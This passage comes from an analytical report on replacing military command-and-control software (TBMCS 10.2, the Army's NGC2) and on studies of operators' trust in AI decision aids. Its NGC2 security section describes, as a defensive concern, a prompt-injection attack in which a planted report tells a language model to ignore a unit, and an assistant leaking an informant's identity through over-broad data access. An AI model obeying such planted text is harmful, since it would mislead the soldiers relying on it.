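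The auditors found that the Air Force had underestimated how complex the job was. The office in charge did not own the 48 applications, so it could not change a program that failed to work with the others. The contractor, Northrop Grumman, assembled the software by hand, which was slow and prone to error. It also gave security too little priority. Its team started with nine people and grew slowly to 40. The Air Force sent two formal warnings, in 2014 and 2015, and the contractor satisfied neither.

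In November 2016 the Air Force assured Congress that there was no suitable alternative to 10.2. It had considered upgrading 10.1 and concluded that this would cost more and take longer than finishing 10.2. Eight months later it cancelled 10.2, after lawmakers declined to move more money into the programme (Defense News, 2017). Senator John McCain said that the Air Force had spent over half a billion dollars in ten years without gaining any meaningful capability, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation's *Air Force Cancels Air Weapons System After Sinking More Than $500 Million*. An official comparison between upgrading and replacing a system is only as reliable as the cost estimate for the replacement, which in this case had already doubled once.

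The Air Force then turned to the Pentagon's innovation unit for AOC Pathfinder, which would deliver software in small pieces. That project grew into Kessel Run, the Air Force software organisation behind KRADOS, the planned successor to TBMCS. Delivering in small pieces reduces the risk of losing everything at once, but it also keeps the old system in use for longer. The air tasking order draws on targets, weapons, aircraft, fuel and airspace, so planners will need TBMCS until new programs cover all of these and can exchange data with everything that now depends on TBMCS. This is probably the main reason it has outlasted the upgrade by nine years.

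Air commanders still had a working system, 10.1, after 10.2 failed. The Pentagon's independent testing office, DOT&E, records that the Air Force assessed an update to 10.1 with software corrections and better security late in 2016, and another update in the spring of 2017. The Air Force lost money on 10.2 and paid extra to keep 10.1 in service longer, but keeping the old version prevented an operational loss.

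### What the Army is building

NGC2 differs from 10.2 in how the Army buys it. The Army tried an early version with a battalion, then in July 2025 gave a team led by Anduril, a defence technology company, $99.6 million to build a prototype for the 4th Infantry Division within 11 months (the U.S. Army's *Army announces Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2) prototype award* (2025)). A second team, led by Lockheed Martin, built a rival data layer for the 25th Infantry Division in Hawaii, so the Army would still have one team if the other failed.

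The 4th Infantry Division received all four layers of NGC2, from applications down to radios. The data layer matters most to an AI decision aid. In the older systems, the artillery program keeps its own record of ammunition and the logistics program keeps another. In NGC2, a gun crew's application publishes its stock to the data layer once, and any application with permission can read it. A model that forecasts shortages would then work from the same count as the officer who assigns fire missions, so a wrong count would reach both.

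Replacement programs often start with fewer functions than the ones they replace. In NGC2's first field trial, Ivy Sting 1, in September 2025, the division fired its guns using a new artillery program called AXS. Anduril, a vendor, wrote on its website that soldiers using AXS fired 26 live missions "in seconds" each, beside crews with the old equipment who struggled with delays. Its account gives no timings or count of errors. About a month later, at Ivy Sting 2, the artillery battalion's commander told reporters that AXS would not be able to fire every type of mission his unit needed until its next release, according to a transcript of the briefing, the U.S. Army's *Next Generation Command and Control* (2025). Until then, a unit that had given up its older software would have been unable to fire some types of mission, even if it fired others faster.

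### The September 2025 security memo

On 5 September 2025, shortly before that first trial, Gabriele Chiulli signed an internal memo that advised treating the prototype as "very high risk", because an enemy could probably get into it and stay there undetected. Chiulli was chief technology officer in the office of the Army's chief information officer, and was responsible for authorising the system's use. Stone (2025) describes three main findings in *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system 'very high risk'*.

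The first was that the Army could not control who saw what, because any authorised user could open every application and all the data, whatever their clearance or duties. A well-designed system checks the user's clearance and role before it returns each record. Without that check, someone who steals one user's password can open everything in the system.

An AI component makes this worse because it reads far more than a person does. A supply sergeant with too much access would have to know that a secret report existed, find it and read it. An assistant that searches the whole data layer could retrieve the report while answering an innocent question. If the sergeant asked why a convoy had been cancelled, the assistant might find an intelligence report and reveal in its summary that the warning came from an informant in a particular village. Engineers can prevent this by letting the assistant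 search only with the permissions of the person asking, but the system must already have checks that enforce those permissions.

Chiulli's second finding was that the Army could not see what users were doing, because the system kept no log of who opened or changed which item and when. After a leak, investigators would not know whose account to examine or which secrets to treat as lost. When software acts for people, a log also has to separate the person's actions from the program's. A model may read 300 records to produce one recommendation. If the recommendation is wrong, staff need to know which records the model used to tell whether the model was faulty or a record was out of date. Logs can also expose an attack in progress, for example when an account that normally opens 40 records a day suddenly opens 40,000.

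The third finding was that the platform ran applications from outside suppliers whose security the Army had not assessed. One contained 25 serious flaws in its code. Three others each had more than 200 possible vulnerabilities that still needed review. Many such warnings turn out to be harmless, but someone has to check them to find out which.

A shared data layer can make a break-in more damaging, since an intruder who takes over the weakest application may reach whatever that application can read. Having more applications also makes a break-in more likely. NGC2 had more than 40 by July 2026. If each of 40 applications had, for illustration, a 1 per cent chance of a serious break-in during a year, independently of the others, the chance of at least one would be about 33 per cent (1 − 0.99^40). Language models give intruders another route, because they can mistake text in a document for an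 instruction. An intruder who controlled a minor application could file a false report containing an instruction to ignore a certain unit. This kind of attack does not appear in Chiulli's published findings, but unassessed software and missing logs would make it easier to carry out and harder to discover.

Pomerleau reported in *Army says it’s mitigated ‘critical’ cybersecurity deficiencies in early NGC2 prototype* that Chiulli also blamed the pace of the work, writing of "a rush to get capabilities into the system" without real oversight.

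The Army and the companies replied that the problems were temporary. Anduril called the findings "an outdated snapshot" and said it had dealt with them in the normal course of development. Palantir said nobody had found vulnerabilities in its own platform, which may well be true, since the criticism covered the prototype as a whole and the outside applications on it. Leonel Garciga, the Army's chief information officer and Chiulli's superior, told Stone in early October that engineers had fixed many of the problems within days or weeks. He thought one application still had some vulnerabilities.

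Palmer Luckey, Anduril's founder, said that Lattice, the company's software, already had the missing features and that his engineers had since switched them on. He also accused the leakers of bad faith, according to Washington Technology's *Army to test next-gen C2 prototype for the second time* (2025). If he is right, the problem was in the setup rather than the design and was much quicker to fix, but a prototype meant for soldiers had been running with its main protections turned off. No outside body has published a retest, so the only evidence for the repairs is statements from the people responsible for the system.

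The Army's under secretary, Mike Obadal, objected to the way the concerns had been raised. He thought the office should have brought the right people into a room, and said "writing a memo is not how we're going to do business". But a memo leaves a record for the next official who has to approve the system, or for a congressional committee that has to fund it, although a conversation may well be faster.

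By November 2025 the Army had also sped up its approvals. Joe Welch, the civilian leading NGC2, said the Army could now approve new software in days instead of up to a year. Much of the old delay was surely waste, but reading 200 warnings about one application still takes time, and the Army has not explained which checks it automated and which it dropped.

### From a single gun to Fort Irwin

The Army enlarged the trials every month or two. Ivy Sting 1 used one gun and one observer, and Ivy Sting 2 used three guns and a drone. Major General Patrick Ellis, the division's commander, said AI had recognised a target in the drone's video, which started a fire mission. His staff had spent the previous week training the model on the wrecked vehicles that the range uses as targets, until it classed them as tanks. The trial shows that the chain from camera to gun works, but it is weak evidence of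 how well the model recognises targets, because the training pictures and the test came from the same range and the same wrecks.

According to GAO, the Army's own test command evaluated a trial held in January and February 2026. The evaluators found progress in all four layers and judged the radio links resilient, but noted that the trial had not stressed the links to their full capacity. They left it to later events to test how the data layer and the cloud behave when connections are jammed or intermittent. In May the whole division took part in Ivy Mass, where a team playing the enemy attacked its networks and radio signals. The Army has announced that the division fought through these attacks, but it has published no results.

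In June 2026 the Army ended the contest between the two data layers. *Army and industry align on common data baseline* (U.S. Army, 2026) describes a single version for everyone, led by Anduril. Anduril's Lattice software and Palantir's Foundry carry data between front-line devices and the cloud. Software from Raft, a third company, keeps a register of what data exists and converts it between formats. Lockheed stays on to install the system in Hawaii. *Army aims to sync two divisions using next-gen C2 by year's end* (Williams, 2026) reported that the Army wanted both divisions aligned by the end of 2026.

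A common data layer means the two divisions don't have to translate between rival designs. It also removes some of the protection of having two teams, because a serious fault in the baseline would now affect every unit that uses it. The Hawaii division has to replace its new data layer with another about a year after receiving it, so even a replacement can quickly become a legacy system.

The largest test came in late July at Fort Irwin, in California's Mojave Desert. About 10,000 people took part in Project Convergence-Capstone 6, a ten-day exercise with more than 90 technologies. DefenseScoop's *‘Ready, but not done’* (2026) counts these people as soldiers of the division, while Military Times (2026) includes allied forces and industry in the figure. The division fought nonstop for nine days against the regiment that plays the enemy there. Computers simulated neighbouring divisions and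 more enemy forces, whose messages let the organisers increase network traffic as they wished (Borgeson, 2026, *Simulated threat environment pushes the Army's NGC2 network to its limits*). The simulation team did not yet have a full model of jammed and failing networks and hopes to have a fuller one by the next experiment.

Ellis said that the common picture of his own soldiers' locations and the enemy's apparent locations worked best and let the division move and fire faster (Axios' *Army turns "the dials up" on next-gen networking in California desert* (2026)). Soldiers whom DefenseScoop's reporter met over four days also liked the live location tracking and some of the AI applications. They complained that equipment overheated, and some cooled their antennas with T-shirts soaked in iced water. They also complained that connections failed fairly often and that applications did not show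 all the data they needed.

Security has improved since the memo. According to Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future*, every application now goes through code scans and a risk assessment before it enters the system. During recent testing, monitoring software detected one application behaving oddly and automatically isolated it while investigators checked for a break-in. Chiulli said nobody could have seen what that application was doing in the first prototype.

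Axios also lists late data and inaccurate AI output among the things that could kill people in combat, but it does not report that either occurred at Fort Irwin. Late data is likely wherever connections drop. A tablet that has lost its link can keep showing the last positions it received. Over 100 assessors collected measurements during the exercise, so the Army may know how old the positions on its screens were and how often the AI was wrong, but it has published neither figure. It also states that NGC2 shortens the time from finding a target to striking it, but does not say by how much.

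Ellis called the result "functional but not optimized". Welch expected the four-layer design to go to other units, though some duplicate applications and weak hardware might not. He also said it is easier to deliver the data and applications to large headquarters than to deliver the radios and small computers to front-line units. Many units may therefore first receive new software on top of older equipment, which is close to an overlay.

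### C2 Fix and the years of overlap

The Army planned for a long changeover from the start. Its interim programme, Command and Control Fix (C2 Fix), gave three divisions and one brigade of a fourth better communications, using mostly off-the-shelf equipment. GAO found that by April 2025 the package contained 19 kinds of hardware, including antennas that hang from tethered drones to extend radio range, handheld devices for soldiers, and kits that link different radios. Commercial software supplies a shared map until NGC2 arrives. After trials with several divisions, the Army recommended strengthening and waterproofing the kits for use in mud, mountains and dense forest.

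Some of this equipment carries over into NGC2, which is why officials call C2 Fix a "down payment". The 25th Infantry Division has run its new data layer on C2 Fix radios and computers. The replacement is only partial elsewhere, too. The Washington Times (2025) reported that the Army was putting new software on the tracking computers already installed in most of its vehicles, partly to avoid the cost of replacing them all.

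The old and new systems will overlap for years. The Army hopes to equip 11 divisions and four corps by the end of September 2032. Officials described to GAO a pace of about two units a year. Over six years that would equip 12 units, or 14 with the two test divisions, one short of the goal even without delays. The Army also plans to replace some older radios and computers within 30 months. If both plans hold, some units will use old applications with new radios from about 2029 until they receive the new system.

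During the changeover, a division with NGC2 may have to support a neighbouring division that still runs AFATDS, the older artillery system. Messages between them will need conversion in both directions, with the same risk of lost scores and changed meanings as with an overlay. Engineers will have to patch two sets of software, and soldiers who move between divisions will have to learn both. Replacement removes these problems only once every unit has changed over.

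### Overlay and replacement compared

The table sets the two approaches side by side, using the Maven Smart System in its American and NATO versions as the overlay.

| | Overlay | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | Contract ceiling for MSS above $1 billion, plus the upkeep of the old systems | Over $1 billion for one division under NGC2; development estimate doubled for 10.2 |
| Time | NATO bought it in six months and connected 15 systems in under a year | 10.2 cancelled after ten years; NGC2 reached one division in a year, with 11 divisions and four corps planned by 2032 |
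| Security | Old weaknesses remain, and write-back adds a way in | Can apply one set of access rules throughout, but the first NGC2 prototype did not |
| Testing | Retest each connection when either side changes | Test the whole stack together, at large scale |
| Fallback | The old system, if staff still know how to use it | The old system until its retirement, then paper or a separate backup |

The cost gap between NGC2 and an overlay looks much smaller when only comparable items are counted. The Army asked for about $3.3 billion for NGC2 in fiscal year 2026, but 89 per cent of that was for radios, satellite links and computers, which an overlay does not include. The other $355 million was for data and applications, and is the fairer figure to compare with the cost of an overlay.

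The long-term cost is still unknown. Equipping eleven divisions at $1 billion each would cost $11 billion, excluding the corps headquarters and upkeep, and armoured divisions will probably cost more than airborne ones. A shortage of money could also slow the programme. In October 2026 the commander of I Corps said that equipping his whole formation by the end of fiscal year 2027 depended on resources he did not control (Ceder, 2026, *Timing to roll out US Army’s NGC2 depends on funds, commander says*). Congress had not yet settled the budget. Ceder gives the Army's request for that fiscal year as $904 million, while Axios and DefenseScoop put it at nearly $4 billion. The two figures probably cover different budget lines.

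The Army has kept signing contracts. On 30 September it gave Anduril $162.8 million for further work on the data baseline, in a deal that could reach $1.8 billion. Two weeks later it announced $93.6 million for nine companies to write applications (Ceder, *US Army taps 9 companies to build next-gen command and control software*, 2026). Striveworks is building the basic AI layer. Its chief executive promises to turn "hours of staff work into seconds" (Breaking Defense, *Striveworks to build AI layer for NGC2 at corps level, Army says*, 2026), but no published test has yet shown this.

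The cases do not show that either approach is more secure. The flaws Chiulli found came from hurriedly putting many applications and a lot of secret data on one platform. An overlay that pools data from 150 sources needs the same access checks and logs, and would be just as exposed without them. Keeping databases separate, as the older systems do, is inconvenient for staff but limits how far an intruder can get from any one of them. The designers of a replacement can build one set of controls for everything, though they still have to turn those controls on. Even a secure system would inherit errors like the one in the Minab entry.

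The main difference between the Air Force's failure and the Army's progress so far is the size of each step. The Air Force tried to join 48 applications, which it did not control, before anyone could use the result. The Army went from a battalion to a division in little more than a year while soldiers found faults, and it could drop a poor application without stopping the rest. Supporters of overlays also recommend working in small steps, which is how the XVIII Airborne Corps improved Maven. But progress with one division in a desert does not show that the Army's approach will work across 11 divisions and four corps, and the Air Force's 10.2 program also looked affordable early on.

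The strongest argument for caution is that switching off the old system removes the fallback. The Air Force could do without 10.2 because 10.1 still worked. At Fort Irwin, some soldiers lost access to parts of NGC2, and others kept maps on whiteboards because they were still learning to use their tablets. A whiteboard can show where a company is, but it cannot calculate a fire mission or keep count of a battery's remaining shells. Before retiring AFATDS in any division, the Army could run an exercise in which that division fights for several days on NGC2 alone, cut the network without warning, and count the fire missions the crews fail to complete.

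## Whether operators trust the aids to the right degree

Whether a force keeps its old systems or replaces them, an operator still has to accept or reject what the software proposes. Operators over-rely on the software when they accept its advice more often than its accuracy justifies. They under-rely on it when they reject advice they should have accepted, which researchers call algorithm aversion. An operator who trusts the software to the right degree might accept its label on a sharp picture of familiar terrain but check the same label on a blurred one. Researchers divide the mistakes that automation bias causes into errors of commission, when operators act on wrong advice, and errors of omission, when they miss something because the software raised no alarm.

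### A simple model of operator and aid

A short formula shows why a good aid can make a team worse. Let *a* be the share of cases in which the aid is right, and *h* the share the human would get right alone. Let *r1* be the rate at which the operator accepts right advice, and *r0* the rate at which the operator accepts wrong advice. An operator who rejects the advice falls back on personal judgement. Then:

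team accuracy = a[r1 + (1 − r1)h] + (1 − a)(1 − r0)h

The first part covers cases where the aid is right. The team succeeds if the operator accepts the advice, or rejects it but still reaches the right answer. The second part covers cases where the aid is wrong, and the team succeeds only if the operator rejects the advice and judges correctly.

The table compares two invented crews that would each be right 85 per cent of the time without help. The trusting crew accepts 98 per cent of correct advice and 80 per cent of wrong advice. The wary crew accepts 50 per cent of correct advice and 10 per cent of wrong advice.

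| | Aid right 95% of the time | Aid right 70% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Human alone | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Trusting crew | 0.96 | 0.75 |
| Wary crew | 0.92 | 0.88 |

When the data feed is good, the crew that trusts the aid does best. If a bad feed then cuts the aid's accuracy to 70 per cent and the crew still relies on it as much as before, the crew does worse than it would with the aid switched off.

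The formula can be rearranged to give the team's gain over the human alone. This is a × r1 × (1 − h), the share of decisions in which the aid corrects a human mistake, minus (1 − a) × r0 × h, the share in which the human gives up a right answer for the aid's wrong one. In 1,000 decisions with the good feed, the aid corrects about 140 of the trusting crew's mistakes and causes 34 new ones. With the bad feed, it corrects 103 and causes 204. This crew breaks even with an aid that is right about 82 per cent of the time. If operators cannot tell right advice from wrong, so that r1 equals r0, an aid helps only if it is more accurate than they are.

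The model makes the strong assumptions that every case has one right answer, all mistakes are equally serious, and checking takes no time. It also assumes that the human is as accurate on the cases the aid gets wrong as on the rest. This is optimistic, because fog or camouflage that fools a classifier often fools a person too. A bad feed may also lower the human's accuracy if the human and the aid depend on the same picture. Finally, the model assumes that the crew's habits stay fixed when the aid gets worse. A crew that noticed the change could adapt, so this assumption depends heavily on crews not noticing.

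### The *Vincennes*, 1988

When the US cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner in July 1988, its crew had largely correct data on their screens. The Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) compared the ship's recordings with the crew's testimony. The recordings show the airliner climbing throughout, reaching almost 13,000 feet when the ship fired its first missile. Several of the crew remembered it descending and gave its altitude as about 7,800 feet.

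The trouble began when one operator trusted a reading too much. Military aircraft carry a transponder that answers a radio challenge with a code, a system called identification friend or foe (IFF). The ship's identification supervisor challenged the aircraft, received a code that the crew associated with Iranian F-14 fighters, and announced an F-14. But the equipment did not follow a moving aircraft by itself. For almost 90 seconds it stayed pointed at Bandar Abbas, the shared civil and military airfield that the airliner had just left, so the reply probably came from a military aircraft on the ground.

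Another operator, the tactical information coordinator, then began reporting that the aircraft was descending and gaining speed, although his own console showed it climbing. Navy medical specialists suggested that the cause was "scenario fulfillment", in which people who are sure of what is happening unconsciously distort new information to fit. The captain's main adviser on air defence passed the reports on without looking at the console in front of him. "I had no reason to doubt them," he testified. Captain Will Rogers was busy with a gun battle against small boats and decided to fire less than four minutes after learning of the aircraft. The captain of a nearby frigate noted the correct height, judged the aircraft harmless and turned his attention elsewhere, but it was not heading for his ship.

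The investigators concluded that Rogers might have held his fire if he had relied only on the ship's computer data. His superiors disagreed about how much the false reports of descent mattered. General George Crist, who led Central Command, thought the last report might have been decisive. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted that it was, given the other signs of an attack.

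Researchers sometimes use the case as an example of algorithm aversion. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) says that the ship's Aegis combat system correctly identified a civilian airliner and that the crew rejected the identification. The official inquiry contradicts this account. Crowe pointed out that Aegis could not identify types of aircraft, and the crew had entered the F-14 label themselves. The crew did overlook a correct altitude, but they also put too much faith in a stray code and in each other's reports. Telling them to trust the machine more, or less, would have addressed only part of the problem.

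The large screens in front of the captain could not show altitude in real time, so he depended on what people told him. As part of the remedy, Crowe recommended improving the display by adding a simple indication of whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, and by separating vital information from the rest.

### Patriot in 2003

US Patriot air-defence batteries shot down two allied aircraft, one American and one British, during the invasion of Iraq, killing three crew members, according to Fox News' *Patriot Missile Problems Caused Friendly Fire Deaths*. Both times, the Patriot operators trusted the software when it was wrong.

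The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) is the fullest public account of either loss. On the night of 22 March, a Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait. The Patriot software classified it as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, and showed it flying straight at the battery. The battery's crew challenged it by IFF and got no reply. They had about a minute to decide, and they fired in what they thought was self-defence.

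The classification rules were very broad because they covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, not just those Iraq might have. The Tornado's IFF probably had a power fault that the cockpit did not show. The battery could have tried a simpler, unencrypted code that all coalition aircraft used, but nobody had loaded it. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so it reached its headquarters only through a radio relay with a neighbouring battery and lacked the wider picture of the airspace. The crew therefore had almost nothing to check the software against and, in the model's terms, were likely to accept wrong advice however careful they were.

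The Patriot crews' training made this worse. The Army had taught them to react quickly, fire early and trust the system. They had practised recognising generic threats, but not false alarms. The British board thought that a short delay would probably have saved the aircraft, because the software would have reclassified it when its flight path changed.

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, found the same combination of weak identification, poor links between air-defence systems and largely automatic operation. It was puzzled that nobody had fixed the IFF problem, which had shown up in many exercises. The board also explained that Patriot's procedures failed in 2003 because their designers had prepared for heavy missile attacks, when crews would have no time to examine each target. That year the batteries engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles, while coalition aircraft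 flew some 41,000 sorties. If the software had mistaken just one friendly flight in 10,000 for a missile, it would have raised about four false alarms in addition to the nine real ones, so nearly a third of its alarms would have been false.

Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) reports that an Army briefing from the same year urged crews to operate Patriot manually and to avoid leaving batteries on their own. The Defense Science Board also wanted operators to have more control, which would require new software, displays and training. A psychologist who began working on Patriot in the late 1970s wrote for the Washington think tank CNAS (2017) that the human aspects of automation are often the hardest to resolve. Patriot followed written rules and did not learn from data, but its crews faced the same difficulty as someone who must approve a classifier's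 label but cannot see the image.

### Experiments with the public and with cadets

Accidents show how trust can fail, but not how often it does. To measure that, researchers give many people the same task and control whether the advice is right. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023; journal version 2024) surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants decided whether a pictured aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy, using features such as the shape of the tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they had 7 or 10 seconds to look at each of ten partly hidden aircraft. They gave an answer, received advice described as coming from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. In some rounds they received no advice. Because this was a survey, no participant's safety or career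 depended on the result.

People with moderate knowledge and experience of AI were the most likely to change their answer on the AI's advice. They did so at an estimated rate of 25 per cent, compared with 20 per cent for those with the least knowledge and experience and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this with the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which beginners overestimate their understanding. Changing an answer was not necessarily a mistake, because the advice was sometimes right. The survey dates from 2022, before most people had used a chatbot, so the knowledge it measured differs from what a recruit has today.

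Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared the results with those of 702 civilians from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The cadets earned a tiny course bonus for finishing, whatever their answers. The main analysis covered the easier rounds, in which a careful observer could find the right answer. Cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9 per cent of trials, against 9.0 per cent for the civilians. By the study's measure, both groups rejected correct advice at nearly the same rate, 44 and 45 per cent.

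Cadets followed wrong advice less often than civilians, which is encouraging, and the difference remained after the researchers adjusted for age, sex, knowledge of AI and performance in practice. The adjusted rates were about 8 per cent for cadets and 18 per cent for civilians. But the civilians had scored only 52 per cent in practice, about the level of chance, while the cadets had scored 77 per cent. A short practice test measures attention and learning imperfectly, so some of the adjusted difference may still come from cadets paying more attention or learning the task better.

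The figures for rejecting correct advice are less reliable. The 236 cadets each had five easy rounds, with AI advice in 44 per cent of them, which would make about 519 trials with advice. The study reports 516, so it seems to include trials in which the AI agreed with the cadet's first answer. A cadet who answered correctly, received correct advice and kept that answer would then count as averse to algorithms.

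A rough correction is possible if we assume that half the advice was right and that the cadets' first answers were right as often as in practice. Correct advice then contradicted them in about 60 trials, and they accepted it in roughly half of these. They accepted wrong advice that contradicted them about 10 per cent of the time. These are the acceptance rates of the wary crew in the table, which loses some of the benefit of a good aid but copes well with a bad one.

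Another limitation of the experiment is that every participant gave an answer before seeing the advice, and so had a reason to defend that answer. An officer who opens a ranked list of targets sees the software's judgement first. The experiment may therefore underestimate automation bias in a headquarters. It also could not measure errors of omission, because participants had no chance to notice something that the aid had missed.

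### Experiments with serving personnel

For *Black Box Warfare* (2026), published in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, researchers rebuilt the interface of a real AI targeting aid and ran two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. According to the abstract, reproduced in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026), they found strong evidence of algorithm aversion, especially when a strike would cause high collateral damage. The aversion weakened when the interface explained the basis of its recommendations.

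The sample is large and made up of the right kind of people, and the result counts against the idea that soldiers approve whatever a machine suggests. But the participants worked on a replica, so their choices led to no strikes, and they knew that researchers were studying them. Lower aversion also does not necessarily mean better judgement. If an explanation makes people accept more right and more wrong advice, the team gains only when the aid is accurate enough. To find out whether explanations improve judgement, the researchers would have to compare acceptance of right and wrong recommendations separately, with and without the explanations.

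The finding also seems to conflict with the press reports of 20-second checks in Gaza. Kahn and colleagues think the early reports about Lavender, an Israeli system that searches data on suspected combatants, were probably mistaken on this point. Citing later reporting in the Washington Post, they attribute Lavender's use to the level of confidence commanders had decided to accept. If so, commanders made the main decision about trust before any operator saw a name. Officers may be sceptical in an experiment and still approve targets quickly under orders to accept a certain score as good enough. Kahn and colleagues accept that such orders could do harm even if no operator had automation bias.

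The evidence on more senior officers concerns what they say they would trust. *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) reports an October 2023 survey of officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges. The survey used a conjoint experiment, in which the officers read descriptions of AI systems with varying features, to find which features affected their trust. They trusted AI more when it was used for non-lethal purposes, when it was precise, when people kept some control, and when international rules governed its use. They also weighed harm to civilians and soldiers against the success of the mission. An earlier commentary, *Trust but verify* (Lushenko, 2024), reported that service members doubted the merits of teaming up with machines in a war against a major power. Their doubts seem thoughtful, but people who call themselves sceptical may still accept a machine's answer when they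 are tired.

The aircraft experiments tested only advice that gave a single judgement, friend or enemy. A language model can also give a fluent argument for a wrong answer, and CSET warns that such models may invent justifications and so make users more likely to accept their errors. An analyst who asks a model to summarise 30 reports may also not have formed an answer of their own before seeing the summary. A useful experiment would give two groups of analysts the same reports and the same faulty summary, have only one group read the reports first, and count how many in each group found the fault.

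### Training

The West Point results suggest that military education can reduce over-reliance, but they do not show which part of it helps. Cadets study AI and military decision-making, practise for combat and know they may one day use these tools. They were also more doubtful than the civilians that AI is more accurate than people, but more enthusiastic about its benefits. To isolate the effect of training, researchers would have to assign some cadets at random to a course and test everyone afterwards.

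A short introduction, such as an hour of slides about what Maven can do, might lead officers who know little about AI to trust it too much. In the nine-country survey, people with a moderate knowledge of AI relied on it most. But the survey compared different people and did not follow anyone through a course, so it does not show that training has this effect.

The content of training matters at least as much as its length. The crew that shot down the Tornado was fully trained, and part of that training was to trust the system. Instructors could include false alarms in exercises and afterwards tell operators which ones they had failed to recognize. They could also lower the aid's accuracy partway through an exercise, without warning, and measure how long the crew takes to notice. This second drill would probably be the most valuable, because in the model the trusting crew's losses come almost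 entirely from keeping its habits after the feed becomes unreliable.

Operators also need to practice without the aid. Rosen and Anderson-Samways warn of deskilling, in which people who keep deferring to software lose the ability to do the work themselves. In the model, deskilling lowers *h*, which makes rejecting a wrong recommendation less valuable.

### Displayed confidence

Cadets responded to what they were told about an adviser's quality. They changed their answers in 8.5 per cent of rounds when told the adviser had "undergone extensive testing and training", and in 4.6 per cent when told it was still being tested. Whether the adviser was an AI or a human analyst made little difference. The young civilians hardly reacted to the description, and in the full nine-country sample the more favourable description raised switching on AI advice by less than two percentage points.

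So a label can influence trained people, which is useful only if the label is true. The researchers chose at random whether the advice was right, so the cadets were wrong to place more trust in the adviser described as well tested. Headquarters staff could likewise trust an aid too much because it is certified as tested, even if they use it in a region where nobody has tested it. They also need to know what the aid checks, which some of Maven's users reportedly misunderstood before the Minab strike.

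A recent record of the aid's local accuracy would be more informative than a general label. Suppose staff independently check 20 of the aid's recommendations each day and issue a warning if four or more are wrong. An aid that is right 95 per cent of the time would trigger the warning on fewer than 2 days in 100. If its accuracy fell to 70 per cent, there would be about an 89 per cent chance of a warning on the first day. These figures assume that the 20 cases are a random sample and their errors are independent. Staff must also be able to establish within a day whether each recommendation was right, which is easier when the aid identifies a vehicle in a clear photograph than when it estimates what an enemy commander intends.

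The effect of explanations on trust is harder to judge. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, which found that the most effective designs made users think critically and check the output independently. Explanations that were too simple or took too much effort to follow could increase misplaced trust, especially among people who knew little about AI. A button that opens the original photograph may therefore help operators more than a paragraph describing why the classifier chose its label.

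### Second looks and certification

A forced second look requires somebody to examine the evidence again before a decision takes effect. Its value depends on how independent that person is of the first reviewer. If one reviewer accepts 80 per cent of wrong recommendations, two reviewers with the same habits, working separately, would both accept only 64 per cent. If the second trusts the first, the figure stays at 80 per cent. On the *Vincennes*, several people worked between the radar and the captain. Some of them agreed that the airliner was descending, but the inquiry could not establish that they had reached that view independently.

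Software could enforce some independence by hiding the aid's label and the first reviewer's verdict until the second reviewer has recorded an answer. The aircraft experiments used a similar sequence, but every participant followed it, so they do not show how much it helps. Second reviews would also take 83 hours of skilled work for 1,000 targets at five minutes each. A commander could reserve them for the recommendations that would cause the most harm if wrong, plus a random sample of the others so that operators do not learn which cases nobody will check.

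Probasco and her co-authors propose certifying operators and units. Of the remedies, this one has the least direct evidence behind it, and the two accidents show that certification can miss the problem. The 1988 inquiry judged the *Vincennes* adequately trained and its air-defence team qualified, apart from one inexperienced officer.

An examination would need to measure separately how candidates respond to right advice and to wrong advice. Ordinary cases contain too few errors for this. If an aid is right 95 per cent of the time, 100 cases contain about five errors, and a candidate who catches three might have a true catch rate anywhere from 15 to 95 per cent. With 50 planted errors, a candidate who catches 30 probably has a true rate between 45 and 74 per cent. But candidates who expect so many errors will be more suspicious than they are on a quiet night shift. Examiners could get a more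 realistic result by planting occasional errors in routine exercises over several months.

### When distrust costs lives

All these remedies slow operators down or make them more suspicious, and suspicion can also lead to deadly mistakes. With the good feed, the trusting crew in the table makes about 44 mistakes in 1,000 decisions, and the wary crew makes 83. If the decisions are about incoming missiles or hospitals on a target list, some of those 39 extra mistakes will kill people. Kahn and colleagues argue that algorithm aversion can do as much harm as automation bias. They also cite psychological research in which people blame harmful action more than equally harmful inaction, which may be one reason critics of military AI write more about over-reliance than under-reliance.

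Patriot's record in 2003 supports their point. Its batteries engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended, and none caused damage or deaths among coalition forces. Crews who questioned every alarm might have spared the two aircraft but let a missile through. The senior officers who reportedly overrode accurate alerts before the Minab strike also trusted their software too little.

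The Australian Army Research Centre describes a moral argument for decision aids, that they could reduce the mistakes soldiers make with little time and information, and one against them, that soldiers who can blame a tool may take less care. Both effects could occur in the same unit, and an average accuracy figure would hide them.

The right degree of trust depends on how much harm each kind of mistake would do, as well as on the aid's accuracy. Suppose that failing to stop a missile would kill 20 people, while firing at a friendly aircraft would kill two. A crew that wanted to minimise expected deaths would fire whenever the chance that the target was a missile was above 1 in 11. A strike on a fixed building usually calls for more certainty, because waiting a day for a new photograph may do little harm, while a wrong strike could kill a school full of children.

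CSET advises commanders to adjust an aid's settings as conditions change, which fits this reasoning better than a single rule for all uses. A Patriot battery might run automatically during a mass missile attack and return to manual control when many friendly aircraft are flying. The choice is harder when missiles arrive while those aircraft are returning. The crew then needs working IFF and a link to headquarters more than it needs to change how much it trusts the software.

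## Whether faster decisions make escalation more likely

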